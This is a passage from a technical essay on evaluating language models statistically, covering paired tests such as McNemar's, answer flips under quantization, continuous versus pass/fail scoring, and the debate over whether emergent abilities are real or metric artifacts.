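FP8 and KV-FP8 have almost the same flip rate, but only FP8's flips are balanced between the two directions. Of KV-FP8's 2,283 flips, 1,241 went in the same direction, and a split this uneven would almost never occur if both directions were equally likely.

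If the two accuracies were treated as independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.44 percentage points, and the loss of 0.79 points would be less than two standard errors. With pairing, the standard error is 0.19 points, and the same loss is more than four. When the models are equally accurate, the variance of the difference is the flip rate divided by N, so a given loss of accuracy is easier to detect when few labels flip. The same 8-bit setting lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama-3.3 70B by only 0.29 points, but with a flip rate of 4.18% the pooled test still detected the loss (p = 0.025).

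A question that never flips takes compute to run without helping the test. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions on which its result never changed. This removed almost half of the benchmark but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that KV-FP8 caused. The dropped questions still matter for measuring the model's accuracy.

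The same reasoning applies to any two sets of labels on the same items. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare models and to compare two ways of scoring one model.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models from a public leaderboard. At the median, an unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Even with the paired test, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size displayed at the 5% significance level. One of them, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, had a p-value of 0.049 by one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 by another.

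### What the unchanged labels leave out

It is true that only flips carry information about a difference in accuracy, but only because accuracy consists of labels.

In the ten-item example, version B halved seven of Model A's scores but changed no pass/fail labels, so McNemar's test has no data to use. A *permutation test* can use the scores. If the two models were equally good, chance would determine which got the higher score on each item, so the evaluator flips the signs of the ten differences in every possible combination and counts how often the total drop is at least as large as the observed one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, tries every combination when there are 12 items or fewer. All seven non-zero differences are drops, so only one of their 128 sign combinations gives a total drop that large. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/128, or about 0.008.

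Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test whenever scores are not binary, and they used real data to check what happens with other approaches. They had the original Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and two compressed versions write answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer by how closely its wording matched the nearest accepted answer, then tested in three ways whether the compressed versions scored lower. The first test used the continuous scores, the second converted them to pass or fail at a cut-off of 0.5, and the third counted the questions on which each model scored higher than the other, ignoring the size of the difference.

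| Version | Average score | p, continuous scores | p, cut at 0.5 | p, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.22% | | | |
| 4-bit weights | 55.26% | 0.00001 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| 8-bit weights | 58.21% | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.0018 |

All six p-values are below 0.05, so the choice of test would not have changed the conclusion at that level. At 0.01, the tests on continuous scores detect both losses, while the tests on thresholded scores detect neither. The gap for the 4-bit version may be larger than it looks, because a test with 100,000 random permutations cannot return a p-value below 0.00001.

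The 8-bit results give a rough estimate of how many more questions thresholded scores need. The one-sided p-value of 0.0014 for the continuous scores corresponds to a drop of about 3.0 standard errors, and the 0.047 for the thresholded scores to a drop of about 1.7. The square of the drop in standard errors grows in proportion to the number of questions, so the thresholded scores would have needed about three times as many questions to match the continuous ones. This is only one sample from one benchmark, so the factor could easily have been two or five.

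Win rates did almost as well as continuous scores for the 8-bit version but much worse for the 4-bit version. The reason may be that some of the 4-bit version's losses were very large, since a win rate counts large and tiny losses equally. Kübler and colleagues do not break the scores down in a way that would show whether this is right.

For two nearly identical models, theory suggests the loss can be far greater than in the table for separate samples. Suppose an update shifts each signed score by a small Gaussian amount that is unrelated to the score and has a tiny mean δ and standard deviation w. Let f be the density of signed scores at the cut-off, and r the flip rate.

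The average of the paired score differences has a standard error of w/√N, so its squared ratio of signal to noise is Nδ²/w². The pass rate changes by fδ, with a variance of r/N, so its squared ratio is Nf²δ²/r. The relative efficiency is therefore f²w²/r. Under these assumptions the flip rate is f times the average size of the shifts, which for a Gaussian is w√(2/π), and substituting this gives

relative efficiency = (π/2) × flip rate

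At a flip rate of 9%, this is about 0.14, so labels need seven times as many items as scores. At 2%, they need more than 30 times as many. Pairing makes both methods more precise, but it helps scores more because an update shifts almost every score slightly and changes very few labels. Real updates won't follow this model exactly, and the ratio will be different if the shifts are erratic or the update mostly rescales the scores.

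### Flips as a measure of change

McNemar's test uses flips to check whether a model has become less accurate. Dutta and colleagues used them to check whether a compressed model is a drop-in replacement for the original, as they argued it should be. They also argued that accuracy cannot show this. They compared models with compressed copies on seven benchmarks, using six ways of storing a model in fewer bits. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

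Gains and losses balance closely even though, on a question with four options, a right answer can become wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's two most probable options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-2 70B's top option led the second by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model was right, but by only 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change: one form of 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of the right answers. A wrong answer that changes becomes right at least a third of the time, since the remaining options are not equally likely, so the higher rate of change among wrong answers roughly offsets the fact that only some of them become right.

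Their count leaves out answers that change from one wrong option to another. Including these would have raised the count by 43% on MMLU. Pass/fail labels also lose this information, regardless of closeness to a cut-off, because "fail" covers every way of being wrong.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when the model is unchanged. They reran the original Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, served it with different software, and moved it to one processor or to older hardware. In theory, none of this should affect the answers, but rounding errors flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results. They also object to treating an accuracy loss below 2 points as negligible, because a much smaller loss is clearly real when measured on enough questions. Flagging every model with more than 5% flips would have rejected FP8, although it had lost no accuracy, and missed the accuracy loss in the 70B model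 with KV-FP8.

Both objections are sound, but they do not refute the original argument. FP8 changed 2,201 results, and a company whose customers rely on particular answers has reason to care about that even if the new model is right as often as the old one. Dutta and colleagues also found that GPT-4 judged models with many flips to be worse at open-ended conversation, although their accuracy on multiple-choice questions had barely changed. The flip rate measures how much a model's behavior has changed, while McNemar's test is used to detect a loss of accuracy. A high p-value from that test also doesn't establish that the two models are equally good. Establishing that would require specifying in advance how large a loss is tolerable.

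The flip rate has no natural zero. Kübler and colleagues say that there is no principled way to state how many flips a harmless change should cause. In practice, that number can be measured. Khan and Tiwari cite work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the serving software or changing the batch.

Dutta and colleagues also proposed using *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), a continuous measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On MMLU, its rank correlation with the flip rate was 0.981, so the two measures ranked compressed models in nearly the same order. Felicio found that this agreement does not carry over from one model or text to another. If a small disturbance doubles in size, the number of flips roughly doubles but KL roughly quadruples, and averaging KL over many tokens gives most weight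 to the few where the disturbance was largest. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models that were made from different original models and measured on different texts, counting a flip whenever the top-ranked token changed. KL was lower for the model with more flips in 11% of the pairs, while total variation, another measure of the distance between distributions, was lower for that model in 1%. A continuous measure keeps more information than a label, but it can still be a poor guide to how many labels changed.

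### Replacing a sampled label with its probability

An evaluator who reports the mean score instead of the pass rate is usually estimating a different quantity. In one case, though, an evaluator can use a continuous score to estimate the pass rate itself. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) starts from the fact that a language model normally picks its answer at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. If it gives the right option a probability of 0.7, it passes that question 70% of the time. A single attempt is scored 1 or 0, but the evaluator could record 0.7 instead.

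Miller writes the result on question i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's average result on that question over many attempts and εᵢ is the luck of a single attempt. If the n questions are a random sample from a larger population, the variance of the average result is

[Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)]/n

where Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and E(σᵢ²) is the average variance due to luck. Recording the probability sets σᵢ² to zero. The expected value of the average stays the same, because the average of many 1s and 0s with a 70% chance of a 1 is 0.7.

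In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Differences between questions then contribute a variance of 1/12. On a question with success chance x, the randomness of a single attempt adds a variance of x(1 − x), which averages 1/6. The total is 1/4 with one pass/fail attempt per question, and 1/12 if the chance of success is recorded instead. That reduces the variance of the average score by two thirds, as tripling the number of questions would.

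Using probabilities instead of sampled answers can reduce the number of questions needed even more when comparing two models. Miller shows that 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power, if the evaluator uses probabilities and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. With one sampled answer per question from each model, the same formula gives about 3,900. These numbers depend on the assumed spread of difficulty. If a model nearly always gave the same answer to a given question, right or wrong, using probabilities would remove little sampling noise.

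The method works only when the model answers immediately, as with a single letter in a multiple-choice test. A model that reasons at length first may reach a different conclusion each time, and the probability of its final letter depends on the reasoning it happened to write. In that case, Miller advises having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results. In the example, two attempts cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

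Those repeated attempts must not count as separate questions. Kübler and colleagues point out that if a model gives the same answers on every run, repeating the runs multiplies b and c without adding evidence, and McNemar's test can then return an arbitrarily small p-value. They therefore average the attempts on each question and apply the permutation test to the averages. In OpenAI's evaluation suite for its GPT-OSS models, each question gets 24 attempts, so averaging turns the pass/fail label into a score with 25 possible values. On two benchmarks, a plain rerun of the 20-billion-parameter model showed no loss (p = 0.76), while a version with a shorter limit on its text lost 7 points, with the smallest p-value the test could return.

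Some evaluators try to remove the luck by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always chooses its most probable answer. Miller advises against this as a way to reduce variance, because it applies a cut-off to every question. On a true/false test, a 0.51 chance of answering correctly becomes 1 and a 0.49 chance becomes 0. In the example with evenly spread chances, this removes the luck but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is no lower than with one random attempt, and more attempts can no longer reduce it. The average can also shift. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model is right two thirds of the time at its normal temperature and three quarters of the time at zero. The second figure may be the right one for a product that will run at temperature zero.

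### When it is better to count passes

The case for continuous scores is strongest when the evaluator wants to detect a shift in the mean of well-behaved scores. Often the quantity of interest is the share of items beyond a fixed line, such as the share of answers bad enough to cause harm. An evaluator could estimate this share from the scores by calculating their mean and standard deviation and looking up the matching area under a normal curve. If the scores really are normal, this beats counting. At a true pass rate of 99%, counting needs almost four times as many items for the same precision. (The factor is lower than 14 because the standard deviation now has to come from the data too, and its error affects the estimate.)

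If the scores are not normal, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose 99% of a model's signed scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% are severe failures with scores around −10. The true failure rate is 1.1%. The mean of all the scores is 2.87 and their standard deviation is 1.63, and a normal curve with those values puts 4.0% of items below zero. Collecting more data would not correct this error, but would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure. Counting failures gives the right answer on average whatever the shape of the distribution, but it takes many items to give a precise one.

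Outliers can also reverse the result about efficiency. For a distribution of any shape, the relative efficiency at a cut-off is σ²f²/[p(1 − p)], where f is the density of scores at the cut-off and p is the pass rate. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, a cut-off at the centre gives 2. Labels would then require only half as many items as the mean score, because an outlier can shift the mean a lot but counts as only one pass or fail. Evaluators who have the scores can instead use the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two separate samples by the ranks of their scores. It is little affected by outliers and, as van Zwet notes, is still about 95% as efficient as the usual test of means when the data are normal.

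Other scores have many values at zero. One statistician asked van Zwet whether it was still wrong to compare the percentages of zeros in trials where many patients end up with no seizures or migraines. Van Zwet replied that two processes may be involved, in which case it can make sense to analyze the share of zeros separately from the number of attacks among patients who have any.

Partial credit for AI agents can produce the same pattern, since an agent that fails to log in gets no credit for any later step. Suppose one agent scores zero on 20% of its tasks and averages 0.6 on the rest, while another scores zero on 40% and averages 0.8 on the rest. Both have a mean of 0.48. The first agent needs help finishing tasks and the second needs help starting them, but neither the mean nor a pass rate at a high cut-off would show this difference.

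A change in spread can alter the pass rate without altering the mean. Another reader of van Zwet's post gave the example of two groups with a mean of zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 2. The share below −0.5 is 31% in the first group and 40% in the second. With 443 people in each group, a comparison of these percentages would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test of the means would not reveal a difference at any sample size, because the means are equal.

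The reader called the difference in percentages spurious because the average effect is zero. Van Zwet answered that this is partly a matter of opinion. In an evaluation of AI models, whether the difference is spurious depends on what the cut-off represents. If scores below −0.5 are answers that could hurt someone, the second model is more dangerous and the difference in percentages is real. If the cut-off is an arbitrary point on a quality scale, calling the second model "worse" would be misleading, because it also produces more answers above +0.5. An evaluator who has kept the scores can compare the two standard deviations to see which kind of change took place.

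## Sudden jumps in capability and the metrics that show them

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as developers make them larger. Much of the disagreement is about scoring, because the same answers can show a sudden jump when researchers mark them right or wrong and steady progress when they give partial credit. This matters for safety because if dangerous abilities can appear without warning, tests on small models can't rule them out in larger ones.

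### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against scale, the curve for an emergent ability stays flat near chance, then rises well above it. The paper measures scale mainly by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

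One of their examples was a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

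People can also misjudge the cause of a flat stretch in scores. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be responsible, and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters.

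Wei and colleagues knew that the metric might be producing the jumps, because exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is identical to the reference, can hide partial progress. In one of two checks, they plotted the *cross-entropy loss* for six BIG-Bench tasks. This loss is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. It fell as model size increased, even among models whose accuracy stayed near chance, so the small models were improving in some way that accuracy did not measure. However, the loss curves could not be used to predict the size at which accuracy would start to rise sharply.

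For the other check, Wei and colleagues took three tasks in which the model writes out its answer and scored them with every metric BIG-Bench provides, including several that give credit for partly correct text. The jump appeared under all of them. Several other emergent tasks were multiple choice, where an answer cannot be partly correct. They concluded that the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps.

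### Five tokens in a row

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric probably explained most of the reported jumps. They started from the finding that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly along a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of p, the probability the model gave to the right token, so p = exp(−loss) also improves smoothly.

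Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, whatever happens to the others, then

exact match ≈ p^L

For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. With five tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the average number of correct tokens from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5, while the exact-match rate, p^L, goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The slope of p^L is L × p^(L−1), which is about 0.3 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.9, so the same small gain in p raises exact match about ten times as much at the higher value.

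The next table applies the formulas to an invented family of models, in which a tenfold increase in size halves the loss.

| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Correct tokens out of 5 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.4 | 14% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 4.1 | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 61% |

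On a test of 100 items, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next smallest would pass about two. A researcher who tested only these two models and the largest would see 0%, 2% and 61%, and might well report a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues name both problems, too few test items and too few large models, as further causes of apparent emergence.

The assumption that tokens are right or wrong independently is false, as they acknowledge. If errors tend to occur together, exact match is higher than p^L. In the extreme case, where a model gets all five tokens right or all five wrong, exact match equals p and the metric adds no bend to the curve. The formula therefore overstates the effect on tasks where one misunderstanding ruins the whole answer.

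It also weakens Wei and colleagues' check with partial-credit metrics. A metric can give partial credit and still be far from proportional to the share of correct tokens. BLEU, one of the metrics in that check, counts matching runs of up to four words, and a run of four matches only if all four words are right. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated a version of ROUGE, another family of metrics, and its score dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

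### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by *edit distance*, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to get the right answer, and the improvement was much smoother. When they enlarged the test set, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

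Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 is one edit away from correct, but it is off by 7,000. They also point out that the graphs for the enlarged test set have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

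Both criticisms are fair, but the p^L formula does predict a steep rise in exact match. Berti and colleagues themselves quote figures for three-digit addition from a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues: 1% accuracy at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If each answer consisted of three independent tokens, the accuracy per token would be the cube root of these figures, or 22%, 43% and 93%. The first step roughly doubles the model's size and the second multiplies it by 13, so these numbers fit steady improvement quite well. This calculation is rough, because real answers sometimes have four digits and GPT-3's tokens don't always match single digits. Going from 8% to 80% is still a huge change for anyone who needs the correct sum, even if accuracy per token improved steadily.

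The outputs of most other model families were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results. They looked for jumps with an *emergence score*, which divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical step from one size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that a researcher had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases were measured by either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which gives credit if the right option has the highest probability.

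The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear on those metrics whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also criticise the emergence score, because the analysis required a value above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a typical step of 10 points, so their emergence score is only (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5, despite the large jump at the end. The hand-compiled list does not have this problem.

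Google had released LaMDA's outputs, which allowed a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the *Brier score*, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, added up over the options.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. As they enlarged a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs, its average error fell smoothly. When they counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the network seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images. A classifier of handwritten digits improved gradually when scored on single images, but abruptly when a pass required it to classify every image in a group correctly.

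These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. They also argue that a few jumps would probably appear by luck alone, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations.

### Tipping points under continuous metrics

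In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remain under a suitable continuous score, which suggests that the metric is not the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on twelve English and Chinese datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

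"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" plots performance against *pre-training loss*, the average loss on the text that a model learns from, instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time performed like a larger one with the same loss. On eight of the twelve datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

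Du and colleagues then scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the right option showed the same tipping point as accuracy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement did not reflect a better ability to answer the questions.

Suppose each question has four options and each position is correct equally often. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The second model's score is half as large, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the evaluated models scored below 0.75 only after the tipping point.

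The same argument applies to the LaMDA results. Du and colleagues suspect that the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options. This is a hypothesis, but without the division one of the small models' scores would be implausibly good. If the scores were divided, guessing would score 0.25 on two of the four tasks, 0.1875 on the third and 0.16 on the fourth, and only the largest LaMDA did better than guessing. The smooth curves may therefore show smaller models becoming less overconfident in their guesses.

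Du and colleagues found that performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually. This change is less abrupt than a jump but just as hard to forecast, because anyone who extrapolated from models with losses above 2.2 would have predicted that performance would stay at chance. Their evidence on continuous metrics is fairly narrow, since it comes from two multiple-choice exams and they scored the mathematics problems only by exact match.

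### Two clusters of training runs

Graphs of ability against model size usually show one training run per size, because large runs are expensive. But a number called the *seed* determines the random parameter values a run starts from and the random order in which it processes the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked how much the seed matters.

Researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. Accuracy across sizes could jump suddenly for one random seed and follow a nearly straight line for another. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average accuracy and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually.

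For example, if the chance of success at four successive model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, a researcher who trains one model of each size will see the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed 54% of the time. Luck determines the size at which this jump appears.

Exact match could still explain the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. They took the loss on each answer's worst token and averaged it over the test. The runs still formed two clusters. This only partly answers the 2023 argument. The score has no sudden cut-off, but one bad token can still give an answer a poor score, and the score is far from proportional to the number of errors.

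A second experiment avoids this weakness. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0% on the benchmark. With 10%, some stayed near 0% and others reached 25% or more. With more than 20%, all scored at about the level of guessing or above.

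In the 10% mixture, the loss on the correct answers also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text did not split. With the 5% mixture, the continuous loss showed clusters among the poor runs that were not visible in the accuracy scores. A larger Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had no cluster of failed runs on the 10% mixture.

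A score near 0% is far worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The failed models were not giving valid answers, and Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. Learning the format might also explain the tipping points that Du and colleagues found on multiple-choice exams. However, their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with similar prompts, which is evidence against this explanation. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is simply harder than RACE, but they did not test this.

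The clearest split between models appeared in a grammar task. Small models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. Their answers on new sentences showed which rule each model had learned. Most six-layer models followed the structural rule every time, and some never did. Three-layer models followed it about 70% of the time on average, applying neither rule consistently. The ability is nearly binary in the six-layer models, so a pass/fail label describes each of them well.

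Forecasting such an ability requires predicting both how likely a training run is to produce the ability and how well the model will perform if it does. Developers can estimate that likelihood for small models by repeating the training, but they can rarely do so for their largest ones. These experiments don't show how much full-sized training runs vary, because the models were small or had only a few layers replaced.

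### The wrong options

A different problem with multiple-choice tests is that scores are hard to predict even when the probability of the right answer improves smoothly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where predictability is lost in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the score followed training compute.

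To calculate accuracy, an evaluator starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between this score and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The evaluator then keeps only the probabilities of the answer options and rescales them to add up to 1. After this step, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of the questions. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to right or wrong reduced the correlations again.

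Most of the damage on these questions therefore came from including the wrong options in the calculation, before anyone applied a cut-off. Suppose that the right option on a four-option question has a rescaled probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has 0.6, it answers incorrectly. A rescaled probability above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer, and one below 0.25 guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

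For a signed score, the cut-off on each multiple-choice question is the probability of the strongest wrong option, which changes as the model grows. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the right answer and the wrong options, presumably because all of them are plausible things to write. Wei and colleagues observed this in 2022 on three multiple-choice tasks, where the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together and separated only at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. The loss had fallen smoothly because the right answers were becoming more probable, but a model is scored as correct only when the right answer is more probable than every wrong option.

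Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the label may change, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the right one. Other questions won't necessarily change in the opposite direction and cancel this out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. They leave open whether that is feasible, because for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

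This helps explain why both sides could cite continuous metrics. The log-probability of the right answer is easy to predict but leaves out the wrong answers. Scores that include them, such as the logit difference or the rescaled probability, are closer to what a multiple-choice test measures but harder to predict.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Developers want to know how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it. They often use training compute to predict the model's loss, or the log-probability it will assign to the right answers, and then convert that into accuracy using a curve fitted to smaller models. Meta used a version of this two-stage method for Llama 3. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried predicting accuracy directly, without the intermediate continuous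 score.

They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They rescaled accuracy on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. If Q is the accuracy, rescaled where necessary, and C is the training compute, their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. This is the same shape of curve as in the 2023 argument, since taking logarithms of p^L gives −log(exact match) = L × (N/c)^α, with a negative α. In the table of five invented models, each exact-match figure is the square root of the one above it, because halving −log Q takes the square root of Q. Krajewski and colleagues found the formula by trying out curves, though, and it also fits multiple-choice tests, where no string of tokens has to be right. The resemblance is not evidence for the p^L explanation.

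Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average relative error was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. This comparison seems to cover five multiple-choice benchmarks, because their individual errors average to exactly 2.0%. Over all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's error averaged 4.7%, and it reached 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on a programming benchmark. The researchers attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to errors in the first stage that grow in the second.

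In this case, an aggregate of pass/fail labels was a better basis for forecasting than a continuous score. Predicting a smoother quantity first does not necessarily help an evaluator predict accuracy, especially if that quantity ignores the wrong answer options.

These forecasts do not settle the dispute about emergence. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when it will first appear. The forecasts also covered only a 6.7-fold increase in compute, whereas several of the 2022 jumps occurred between the GPT-3 models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, which differ in compute by a factor of about 14.

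Another approach is to stretch the accuracy scale. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to

ln[(accuracy − a)/(1 − accuracy)]

where a is the floor, such as 0.25 for guessing among four options. With that floor, a rise from 26% to 30% moves the transformed score by about 1.7, and a rise from 60% to 64% moves it by only 0.2. Small gains near chance become visible, but so does noise. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 26% has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is more than its distance from guessing.

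*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how pre-training loss relates to task performance. A simple linear trend, after a suitable transformation, fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. This is compatible with the success of the direct formula, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to models built with one training recipe. When they switched to a dataset of general web text, the formula still worked on eight benchmarks, but performance on code and mathematics fell to chance.

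The average loss may also be too crude a summary. Two models can have the same average while one is better at the words that a task depends on. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore replaces the fitted curve with a small neural network, which uses a model's losses on individual tokens and its past accuracies to predict a range of likely accuracies later in training. This keeps the continuous information that averaging removes and also uses the past pass/fail results.

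### Where the dispute stands

Few researchers now argue that every reported jump in capability is real, or that every one comes from the metric. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that choosing metrics carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues, may be the hardest result for a purely metric-based explanation. The researchers trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, the models memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition appeared in the loss itself. In the p^L argument, a metric turns a smooth improvement in each token's probability into a jump, so the argument does not apply if the probability of the relevant tokens changes abruptly. Such a change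 is possible even when the average loss over all text is smooth, because a few facts contribute very little to the average.

Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six others, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. But the models came from many developers and differed in their training data. If each model family jumped at a different size, combining the families would blur the jumps into a gradual rise, so the analysis cannot rule out jumps within a family.

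Some researchers think performance curves are the wrong evidence for emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence requires a new and simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. By this definition, a jump in a model's scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The definition may be better for scientists, but developers can't use it to predict what the next model will be able to do.

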